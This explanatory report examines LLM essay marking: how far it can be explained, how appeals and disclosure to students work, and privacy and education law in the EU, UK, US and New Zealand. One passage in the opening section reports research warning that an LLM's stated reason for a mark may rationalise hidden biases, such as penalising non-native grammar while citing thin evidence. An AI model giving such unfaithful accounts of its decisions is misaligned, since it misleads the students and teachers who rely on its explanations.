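Explaining a mark can mean saying what produced it or showing that the work deserves it. The invented formula used earlier gave an essay 60 based on its word length and number of commas. That account of the mark is complete and true, but it is useless to the student, who would learn that ten more commas would have added five marks.

An LLM has the opposite problem. It might justify a mark of 60 by writing that the essay explains collective security well but says too little about Manchuria. A teacher might give the same reason, and it might be a good one, but it may have nothing to do with how the LLM arrived at the mark.

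If the teacher asks an LLM for a mark and then a reason, the LLM writes the mark first, so the reason can't have produced it. If she asks for the reason first, it can influence the mark, but so can anything in the essay that the reason leaves out. Williamson cites Naismith and colleagues, who studied GPT-4's marking and warned that its rationales might be rationalisations of marks that really depended on "biasing features". For example, an LLM could mark an essay down for grammar typical of Korean speakers but write that the evidence was thin.

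The history teacher can test a rationale by changing the essay. If the rationale is that the essay lost marks for neglecting Manchuria, she can add two good sentences on Manchuria and have it marked again. She would need to have each version marked many times, because an LLM's marks vary between runs. If they typically vary by 4 marks in 100, as in the Brazilian study, the difference between the two averages would still be uncertain by about 4 × √(2 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8 marks after ten runs of each version. A developer can run this test on a sample of essays, but a teacher can't run it each time a student asks about a mark.

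Researchers have also built tools that estimate which words most influenced a model's output. Lottridge and colleagues, whom Williamson quotes, judged in 2024 that none of these tools yet gave excellent results for neural networks. Some of them build a second model to explain the first, and the second model can be wrong about what caused the mark.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by splitting the decision into steps. In a "concept bottleneck" model, the AI first judges qualities that people understand, and a simple formula then combines those judgements. For the 40 argument marks, an LLM could answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the essay explains why America's absence weakened the League, with four marks for each yes. A student with 24 marks would see which four questions the LLM had answered no to. She still couldn't see why, but she could show her teacher a paragraph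 that made the missing point, and the teacher could check it in a minute. However, ten separate questions may not capture everything that makes an argument good.

A school may be able to get better explanations without accepting worse marking. Williamson cites researchers who call it a "widely-held myth" that opaque systems are always or usually more accurate than ones people can interpret.

### Human markers can't fully explain themselves either

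Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics of opaque software expect more of it than of people. Their examples come from outside education. Someone deciding on a loan may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, then sincerely give a reason based on income. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning before rejecting it:

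1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

The claim about human decision-makers fits marking quite well. The history teacher may have given an essay 60 partly because the handwriting was untidy, or because she had just read a brilliant one. If the student asks why, the teacher will talk about evidence and argument, and she will believe what she says. Williamson accepts that people can't fully and faithfully explain how they reach decisions, and notes evidence that examiners use rules of thumb and their memory of what each level looks like as well as the written criteria.

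People may also be too easily satisfied with human decisions. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who asked why the public wants explanations for algorithms' decisions when judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain all of theirs. The researchers think people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Some philosophers, including Günther and Kasirzadeh in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that software should meet a higher standard than people even if both are equally opaque. Maclure and Adams instead dispute that people and AI are equally opaque.

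According to Williamson, Maclure replies that Zerilli and colleagues compare a machine with an isolated human mind, when important decisions are made by institutions such as courts. Maclure concludes that the faults of individual people do not justify "leniency" in regulating AI.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023), which is about medicine, builds on Peters's *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. Peters holds that an expert's decision can rest on reasons she can't report, because she absorbed her profession's norms while training. Other people can then find the reasons by studying those norms. Adams sees no obvious advantage in getting the explanation from the decision-maker rather than from others. He thinks AI decisions lack a comparable link to shared norms, even though people choose the training data and settings.

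Both replies work well for an exam body. Suppose an examiner gives 12 out of 20 and can't say exactly why. A senior examiner who trained with the same sample scripts can usually reconstruct the reason, or see that there isn't a good one. The exam body also monitors her marks, which gives some protection against influences she doesn't notice.

But Maclure's reply shows only that marking needs good institutions around it, and an exam body could build those around software too. Adams's reply is harder for a developer to answer, because giving an LLM the mark scheme and sample scripts doesn't show that its marks follow from them. The developer would need evidence from tests, such as altering the essay and seeing how the mark changes.

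Maclure's reply is weak when applied to a single classroom teacher, who usually marks without an exam body's safeguards. Adams's reply still has some force, since another history teacher could read the essay and probably see why the first teacher gave it 60. But if she gave that mark because of untidy handwriting, nothing in the norms of history teaching would explain it.

The teacher's main advantage is that she can sit down with the student and the essay and defend the mark. She has to show how the essay fits the description of a "sound" essay and listen if the student points out something she missed, but she doesn't have to remember what she was thinking when she gave the mark. So she could do the same for a mark that software proposed, if she reads the essay and is willing to change the mark. If she reads only the LLM's rationale and repeats it, she is just passing on the software's explanation.

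This kind of defence doesn't reveal every error. If software took three marks off every student who is learning English, a teacher could probably defend each of those marks, because 57 and 60 are both reasonable for the same essay. A school or exam body therefore needs to compare marks across many students as well as explain individual ones.

### What an appeal can correct

A second marker can correct obvious mistakes, such as a missed page or an acceptable answer marked wrong. She is less useful when two good markers could reasonably differ. Suppose she raises a 60 to a 63 and the student gets into the advanced class as a result, although nobody has shown that 60 was wrong. A sensible rule would let her change a mark only if she couldn't defend the original.

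Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told the House of Commons Education Committee in January 2026 that appeals would be hard to run if AI were the primary marker (transcript of *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). He said a student should be able to ask why an examiner gave a particular mark, and that this is difficult when the mark comes from "an impenetrable black box". He also called it a principle of natural justice that a student can have a different human being look at their work.

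He then raised two problems. The AI might not change its mark when a human reviewer thinks it is wrong. And if the reviewer is right, the same software may have given other candidates wrong marks too, including those who never asked for a review.

When a reviewer and the software disagree, an exam body could rule that the reviewer's mark counts. But students who appeal would then have a different marker from those who don't, which can be as unfair as routing only some scripts to human markers. If the software marked more harshly than reviewers on average, and the exam body didn't correct this before releasing results, students could gain marks just by appealing.

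A more serious problem is that a successful appeal corrects only one student's mark. If software undervalues a legitimate interpretation of the League's failure, the other students who argued the same way keep marks that are too low. Few of them would ask for a review if they behaved like the students in the political science classes that GPT-4 marked.

The answer to Bauckham's question is that a successful appeal should lead the exam body to look for the cause and check similar scripts. With an LLM, it is hard to decide which scripts are similar when nobody knows what lowered the mark. The exam body would probably need people to re-mark a sample before universities filled their places.

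### Who would appeal?

An exam body could let software do all the first marking and have people read only the scripts that students challenge. Williamson notes a continuing debate about whether organisations should have people review every automated decision or only contested ones. Reviewing only contested marks would cost very little and would focus examiners' time on the marks students think are wrong.

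Relying on appeals would also leave many wrong marks. Suppose two schools each have 1,000 students, and at each school the software marks 40 students too low and 40 too high. In one school, 60% of the undermarked students appeal, and in the other 10% do. If every appeal succeeds, the first school still has 56 wrong marks and the second has 76. Even if all the undermarked students appealed, each school would still have 40 marks that are too high.

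Schools probably do differ this much in practice. Some Texas districts paid for thousands of rescores, while another decided that requests weren't worthwhile. Students' expectations also affect who appeals. Bauckham described a candidate who appeals because the grade doesn't match her memory of how she did. A student who usually gets 75 will notice a 58, but one who is used to 58 may accept it even if this essay deserved 70. If so, appeals would do least for students who have just improved.

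Students might challenge software more readily than a teacher. Swanson says his students will tell him when the AI gets something wrong, but not when he does. When his tool wrongly took off points, the cause was almost always a cropped screenshot or faint writing, so he could look at the work and restore the points. His class may be unusual, though. In the political science classes, students asked for a new mark slightly less often when GPT-4 had marked the answer than when a person had.

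Students may also dispute a mark by citing marks from other AI systems. Watkins, in *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide*, asked university teachers to imagine a student who gives the essay, instructions and mark scheme to three AI systems and demands a higher grade because all three gave one. LLMs can differ by a fifth of the scale in their average marks for the same essays, so a student who tries enough of them will probably find a generous one. The teacher should look at the essay again, but three higher AI marks are weak evidence that her own was wrong.

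For daily exercises, it is reasonable to rely on students to object, especially if their work would otherwise only get a tick. An exam body that relied only on appeals when awarding certificates would accept errors it had not tried to find, so it should also have people check a random sample of scripts. The sample would include scripts from students whose marks were too high and from those who would never complain.

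### Thanked for a comment he hadn't read

Swanson built his tool after two days of field trips in 2024 left him with about 450 assignments to mark. He later added a feature that sent the AI's mark and comment straight to the student. One student told him that an encouraging comment had led him to redo the work and hand it in again. Swanson had neither written the comment nor seen it. The comment wasn't wrong, he says, but the student believed he was hearing from his teacher.

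In April 2026 Swanson removed the feature, and he now reviews every draft mark and comment before students see them. He says this means checking the work against the mark scheme, and that the process is still fast. Checking 450 assignments at one minute each would take seven and a half hours. If he spends much less than that, he can't be checking most of them very thoroughly. In that case, telling students that "the teacher reviews every mark" could mislead them almost as much as saying nothing.

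Telling students that software read their work has a practical purpose as well as an ethical one. A student who knows that the software read a photograph of her work can check whether the photograph cut off a line, which she has no reason to do if she thinks her teacher read the original.

### Does telling students raise or lower trust?

The experiments on feedback suggest that students usually think less of a comment once they know it came from AI, but that falsely telling them a human wrote it can do more harm if they find out.

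Students had mixed reactions to an openly automated exam. Watkins describes how Panos Ipeirotis had an AI voice agent examine his students orally and three AI models mark the transcripts, for about $15. Ipeirotis also read the transcripts and judged the models less biased than himself. Only 13% of his students preferred this kind of exam, while 57% wanted a traditional written one. 83% found it more stressful, but 70% agreed that it tested their understanding. The students were reacting to the AI examiner, the oral format and the AI marking together, so we can't tell from the survey how much they minded the marking.

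Students also seem to want different information about marking from what regulators want them to have. Swanson's students, who know he made the tool, care mainly whether feedback is fast, the mark scheme is clear and the grade is fair. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, argues that even a technically perfect marking system would fail if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes. Ofqual also has to think about parents, employers and universities. Williamson recalls the strong reactions when algorithms and teacher assessment replaced the usual grading arrangements during the pandemic.

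Few parents could describe how exam bodies standardise examiners, so it may be too much to expect them to understand how the marking system works. They can more reasonably expect to know who is responsible for a mark, and an exam body can tell them that whether a person or an AI did the marking.

Being open about the use of AI won't necessarily make people more confident in it. Williamson cites Laux and colleagues, who found that measures meant to build trust through transparency can have "ambiguous effects" and sometimes "backfire". A loss of trust can be useful, because students who learn that software marked their work and become quicker to question it will catch more of its mistakes. But a school should worry if disclosure makes students stop reading the comments or start to doubt marks that a teacher gave herself.

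The wording of what students are told about AI probably matters. Williamson quotes a notice that a writing tool called AcaWriter attaches to its feedback: "Remember, AcaWriter does not really understand your writing the way people do". The notice adds that it's fine if the student thinks the tool got something wrong. Swanson advises schools to replace "AI may be used" with a statement of what the AI does and what the teacher does. The history teacher could tell her class that software wrote the comments on their week-five drafts and that she read six of the 30 sets. She could add that she marked the final essays herself, and that anyone who disagrees with a mark can bring her the essay and the mark scheme.

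## What do privacy and education law allow?

In most places, the law lets schools use AI on student work if a contract controls what the AI company does with that work. European and British data protection law adds special rules for serious decisions in which no person has a real say, and these rules may still apply if a teacher only gives the AI's decision a quick approval. England's exam rules are stricter than its privacy law. New Zealand, by contrast, lets software decide most students' results in a national writing test.

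### Where an essay goes

Suppose the history teacher pastes an essay into a chatbot through her own personal account. The text may include the student's name, class and school. In an essay on the League of Nations, a student might also mention that her grandparents fled Manchuria, and a personal essay might disclose an illness, a religion or a parent's arrest. Writing style can reveal personal information too. In Johnson and Zhang's research, GPT-4o could predict a writer's ethnicity from unlabelled school essays.

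The essay first goes to the company that runs the chatbot. If the teacher uses a specialist marking tool instead, the essay may reach three companies: the tool's maker, the developer of the underlying LLM and the firm whose computers they rent. Each company may keep copies in chat histories, error logs or backups.

How long an AI company keeps a student's essay depends on the type of account, and deleting the essay may not erase it from the company's records. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order covered personal accounts but not enterprise and education contracts, and a judge lifted it later that year.

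Several large AI companies also train their models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. A trained model rarely repeats a particular essay word for word, but the company has still used the student's work to build a commercial product without anyone asking her.

| Arrangement | Who outside the school gets the essay | Does it train a model? | What can still go wrong |
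|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's personal chatbot account | The AI company, on terms the teacher accepted | Depends on her settings | The school may not know it happened |
| School contract | The tool's maker and its suppliers | Only if the contract allows it | A supplier may have a breach or keep copies too long |
| School contract, with a code instead of the name | The same companies | Only if the contract allows it | The content may still identify the student |
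| Model on the school's own computer | Nobody | Only if the school trains one | The school has to keep the computer secure |

When a school sends student essays to an AI company for assessment, a contract matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the two different responsibilities. The school is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the essays. The company is a "processor", which may use them only on the school's instructions and must delete or return them when the service ends. A company that trains its own products on the essays is pursuing its own purposes, so it needs its own legal justification.

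Essays and marks count as personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exam answers of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data.

Replacing names with codes reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The school, which holds the list of codes, must still treat the data as personal.

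Running a model locally solves most of these problems, and it doesn't have to make marking worse. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, came much closer to the human average than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which schools can use only over the internet. But a model that size needs expensive hardware, and few schools have someone who can maintain it.

### Does privacy require a human marker?

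Sending student work to an outside company puts personal information at risk, which is the usual privacy argument for keeping teachers in charge of marking. But that risk depends on who receives the work and has little to do with who decides the mark.

Having a person do the marking doesn't by itself protect students' privacy. If a teacher marks all 30 essays herself but pastes them into her personal chatbot account for help with the comments, the students have almost no protection. If another school lets a model on its own computer set the marks, nobody exercises any judgement, but no essay leaves the building. Human marking also shares personal information when an exam body sends scripts to examiners whom the students have never met.

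Privacy concerns can rule out particular tools. If no acceptable tool exists, a school has to mark by hand until one does. Williamson treats privacy as a factor in choosing between an exam body's own model and an outside company's.

A different argument in data protection law comes closer to requiring a human marker. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the GDPR's rule on automated decisions with human dignity and says the rule stops a person becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". That concern would remain even if the essay never left the school. But it needs its own justification, and the GDPR applies it only to some decisions, with exceptions.

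### When a score becomes a decision

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. AI comments on a student's draft don't have such effects, but refusing a student a place in the advanced class could well have them.

Even when all three conditions hold, the article allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Consent is a weak basis for a school because a student who fears the consequences can't freely refuse. A state exam body would more plausibly rely on a law that includes suitable safeguards.

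When an automated decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let people get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. A person might therefore not be involved until after the software has decided. Article 22 makes fully automated marking harder to justify for serious decisions, but it doesn't require a person to set every mark.

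The word "solely" could let a company argue that its software only produces a score and that somebody else makes the decision. The Court of Justice limited this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the agency argued that it had only helped the bank decide.

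The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in the law's protection. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains.

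The history department's rule could work in much the same way. Suppose the software marks the essay, the teacher releases the mark without reading the essay, and a colleague then refuses the student a place in the advanced class because her total is too low. Two people have handled the case, but neither has judged the essay, and a low total always leads to refusal. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the software's mark might itself be the decision.

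A court could find two differences important. The essay counts for only 40% of the total, and the teacher marked the rest. SCHUFA was also an independent company with its own responsibility for the score, whereas a school that buys marking software remains responsible for its use, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller in a school. The comparison is strongest where a single automatically marked exam decides the outcome.

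### When a teacher's approval counts

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's rules on automated decisions by adding new articles to the UK version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. Profiling means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance or behaviour.

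The UK also relaxed the ban. An organisation can now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells the people concerned and lets them respond, get a human to step in, and contest the result. Stricter rules apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. These rules could apply if a student writes about her own depression and the mark depends on that part of the essay.

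Neither version of the law sets a minimum number of minutes or essays. The guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 say that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This is stricter than a literal reading of *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, in which Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. Under that reading, one click would be enough. The table applies the guidelines' standard to the class of 30.

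| What the teacher does | Would it count as meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Releases all 30 marks with one click | Very probably not |
| Reads the software's reasons but not the essays | Doubtful, since she can't tell whether the reasons are true |
| Reads every essay and can change any mark | Very probably |
| Reads only the essays of students who appeal | Not in the first decision, though the appeal is a safeguard |

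Her speed could be evidence. If she approves all 30 marks in ten minutes, she averages 20 seconds on each. At 250 words a minute, she could read about 83 words of a 1,000-word essay in that time.

The Court in SCHUFA relied on the fact that banks nearly always followed a low score, so a teacher who never changes the software's marks might seem to draw strongly on them, even if the marks are sound. A school could better defend its process by keeping a record of a few essays that the teacher marked before seeing the software's mark. Even a review that satisfies the law can miss mistakes, as happened with the Greek teachers.

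### The EU AI Act

The GDPR governs personal data, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risks. It puts four educational uses in its high-risk class:

- deciding who gets into an institution or which one they attend;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing what level of education somebody should receive;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

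The second use has no exception for low-stakes work, so software that marks practice exercises and chooses the next one could be high-risk too. The fourth covers only behaviour "during tests", so an AI-writing detector that a teacher runs on homework doesn't clearly fit, although its results can lead to a serious penalty.

A system on the list can fall outside the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The Act gives four examples: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves completed human work, looks for departures from a person's earlier pattern of decisions, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. For example, software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern can fall outside the class, provided that it doesn't replace or influence her assessment without proper human review.

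A program that turns handwriting into text for the history teacher probably performs a narrow procedural task. One that tidies the wording of comments she has written improves finished human work. A company would have a weak argument for calling a suggested mark "preparatory" because she has the final say, since a mark she sees before deciding is likely to influence her. The exceptions also don't apply to any system that profiles people, and a program that builds a picture of each student's ability over several essays probably does.

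Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. The school must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't require this person to approve each mark, so checking a well-designed sample of marks might comply.

Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can also ask the school for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but can't demand an account of everything that happened inside the model. A teacher who has read the essay could give most of this explanation, which is close to the one people should get on ethical grounds.

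The main duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before then. The GDPR applies in the meantime. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer students' emotions, except those used for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers, for example, exam-monitoring software that claims to detect anxiety.

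### American law

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, the main US student-privacy law, generally requires schools and universities that receive federal education funding to get written consent before they disclose identifiable information from a student's education records. An exception covers contractors who do work the school would otherwise do itself, if the school directly controls how they use the records. This exception can cover a marking company with a proper contract, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot that a teacher uses on her own account, under terms the school never agreed to.

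FERPA protects records that a school maintains. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that students could grade each other's work and call out the scores, because the papers weren't yet education records. An essay the teacher has collected and graded is much more likely to be protected. Families have little power to enforce the law, since the Court held the same year that students can't sue under FERPA. The usual threat is that the government will withdraw funding, a penalty so severe that the threat is rarely credible.

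The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act gives extra protection to children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission tightened the rules under the Act in 2025. A company must now get separate parental consent before it shares a child's data with others for purposes that aren't necessary to its service, and the Commission said that these purposes generally include training AI.

None of these federal laws specifies who must decide a mark. FERPA lets families ask a school to correct an inaccurate record, such as a 64 entered as 46, but it doesn't let them argue that an essay deserved a higher mark. Texas can therefore score its state tests by computer while complying with federal privacy law.

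State legislators have begun to partly protect the teacher's role. In 2025, Illinois changed its community college law to require that a qualified person teach each course and to prohibit using AI as the only source of instruction. An instructor who marks with AI could still comply.

American courts have also limited how universities monitor exams. In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio held that Cleveland State University conducted an unreasonable search by making a student show his bedroom on camera before a remote test. The scan would have been just as intrusive whether a person or software reviewed the video.

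### England's sole-marker rule

England's privacy law would now allow an exam body to mark automatically with the right safeguards, but Ofqual doesn't allow it. In April 2024, Ofqual said that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that the risk of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks could make AI marking unfair. It called its approach precautionary and said it would need more evidence before accepting AI as a sole marker.

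The rules' definition of an assessor as a person is a weak reason on its own, because the regulator can change it. The risks are a better reason, though evidence about a particular exam could show that they are lower there. The rule is best understood as a judgement about present systems. This fits Ofqual's more recent view that AI is promising for quality assurance and training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking (Ofqual, 2026).

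Ofqual accepts some automation. It doesn't count computer marking as AI if human experts have set the acceptable answers and the system can't adapt beyond them. In December 2023 it told exam bodies that using AI as the only remote invigilator is unlikely to comply with its rules.

The rule covers regulated qualifications, so it doesn't stop a teacher from using AI for marks that only her own school sees. It does apply to some work that teachers mark. Gateway Qualifications applies it wherever a school or college marks assessments for Gateway's qualifications, including assessments the college wrote. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* lets its centres use AI to help with marking but holds the assessor fully accountable for each mark. It also sets requirements for privacy and accuracy.

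### New Zealand's writing test

New Zealand has allowed much more. Its students must meet literacy and numeracy standards to gain the National Certificate of Educational Achievement, the main school qualification. Computers have marked the reading test since 2021, mostly by checking multiple-choice answers, according to *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* from the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA). They also mark parts of the numeracy test, and people mark the rest. Only the writing test uses AI to judge extended answers, and people mark any that students write on paper.

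Each student writes two pieces, and a marker scores each from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure. The student either achieves the standard or doesn't. Since May 2025, software has given the first score to every piece that students submit digitally. People then re-mark the scripts close to the pass boundary, and their mark replaces the software's.

Like Texas with its automatic rescoring, New Zealand has people check the scores where a small mistake matters most, but it checks scores on both sides of the boundary.

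The teachers' union quoted the authority as claiming "80+%" agreement with human markers. Several figures of about that size measure different things.

| When | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | Achievement results, from about 35,000 responses | About 80% |
| May 2025, first live use | Exact score on one criterion, mostly near the boundary | 64.9% |
| May 2026 | Exact score on one criterion | 79.6% |
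| May 2026 | Exact total for one piece, out of 16 | 40.1% |
| May 2026 | Total within one point | 84.5% |

NZQA's *Official Information Act Request* (2025), a reply to a member of the public, compares the trial's 80% agreement with rates for human markers, who agreed 87% of the time when checking end-of-year exams and 75% when moderating work that schools had marked. These were different tasks, so the figures can't show that the software matches people on this test. At 80% agreement, the software and human markers disagreed on about 7,000 of the trial's 35,000 responses, which is why the check near the boundary matters so much.

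Human checking has been thorough so far. NZQA reports that in May 2025, 43 people re-marked work by 20,128 students, over 36% of the total, without seeing the software's scores. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) describes a plan for May 2026 that sent about 16,500 scripts, or 30%, to people. About 10,000 were near the boundary, up to 1,000 had very low or high scores, and roughly 5,500 were flagged for low software confidence or a safety concern.

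The union's figure of 34 check markers this year, down from 100 in 2024, roughly matches the drop in human marking. People still marked the live test in 2024, but by 2026 they marked just under a third of the scripts. The software has replaced most of the human marking without obviously increasing each marker's load.

The software was the sole marker for the other 70% of students, which Ofqual's rule would probably forbid. Article 22 might also apply, although New Zealand isn't bound by the GDPR and its own Privacy Act has no equivalent rule. These students were the furthest from the boundary, so the software was least likely to change their results. But nobody has measured how often it changes a result, because people re-marked only selected scripts. Dong and Darr recommend also re-marking a random sample of 500 to 1,000.

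New Zealand's handling of student data also shows how privacy can conflict with fairness. The authority used a commercial model in 2025, then replaced it for the May 2026 test with its own model, which it trains on past students' writing and retrains after each round. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) says the new system runs on Amazon's cloud, so even an in-house model can involve an outside company. *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) found that the authority's own model matched human markers on 79.7% of scores from May 2025, compared with 64.9% for the commercial model. The comparison slightly favours the in-house model because the reviewers merged the two lowest scores.

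The data that Dong and Darr received included student numbers and flags for gender, ethnicity and socio-economic background. Without those flags, they couldn't have tested for bias. They found only small differences. Their figures show that the software slightly widened the gap between Pacific students and others on all four questions, by an average of about 0.03 of a point per criterion, or roughly a quarter of a point out of 32 over a student's eight criterion scores. That would rarely change a result, but an exam body that deleted the flags to protect privacy couldn't detect it.

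NZQA introduced AI marking to speed up results, and it returned them between 3.5 and 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024, according to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. Earlier results are useful because students who fail can get help and sit the test again. NZQA expected no savings in the short to medium term, because connecting the software to existing systems costs more than the software saves on markers.

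Some of the contrast with England comes from the tests themselves. New Zealand marks tens of thousands of students at a time against one set of tightly defined writing criteria, with only two possible results. England's exam bodies would need evidence for dozens of subjects, each with several grades. New Zealand may soon face the same difficulty. In *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025), Klinkum, the authority's chief executive, described plans to test AI marking on other end-of-year subjects. Dong and Darr say each new standard would need its own training data and validation.

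They also suggest saving time near the boundary by checking fewer scripts or by showing markers the software's scores instead of having them mark blind. Blind marking is the strongest part of New Zealand's safeguard. If markers saw a suggested score first, they would be in the same position as the Greek teachers, on the scripts where a one-point error decides whether a student passes.
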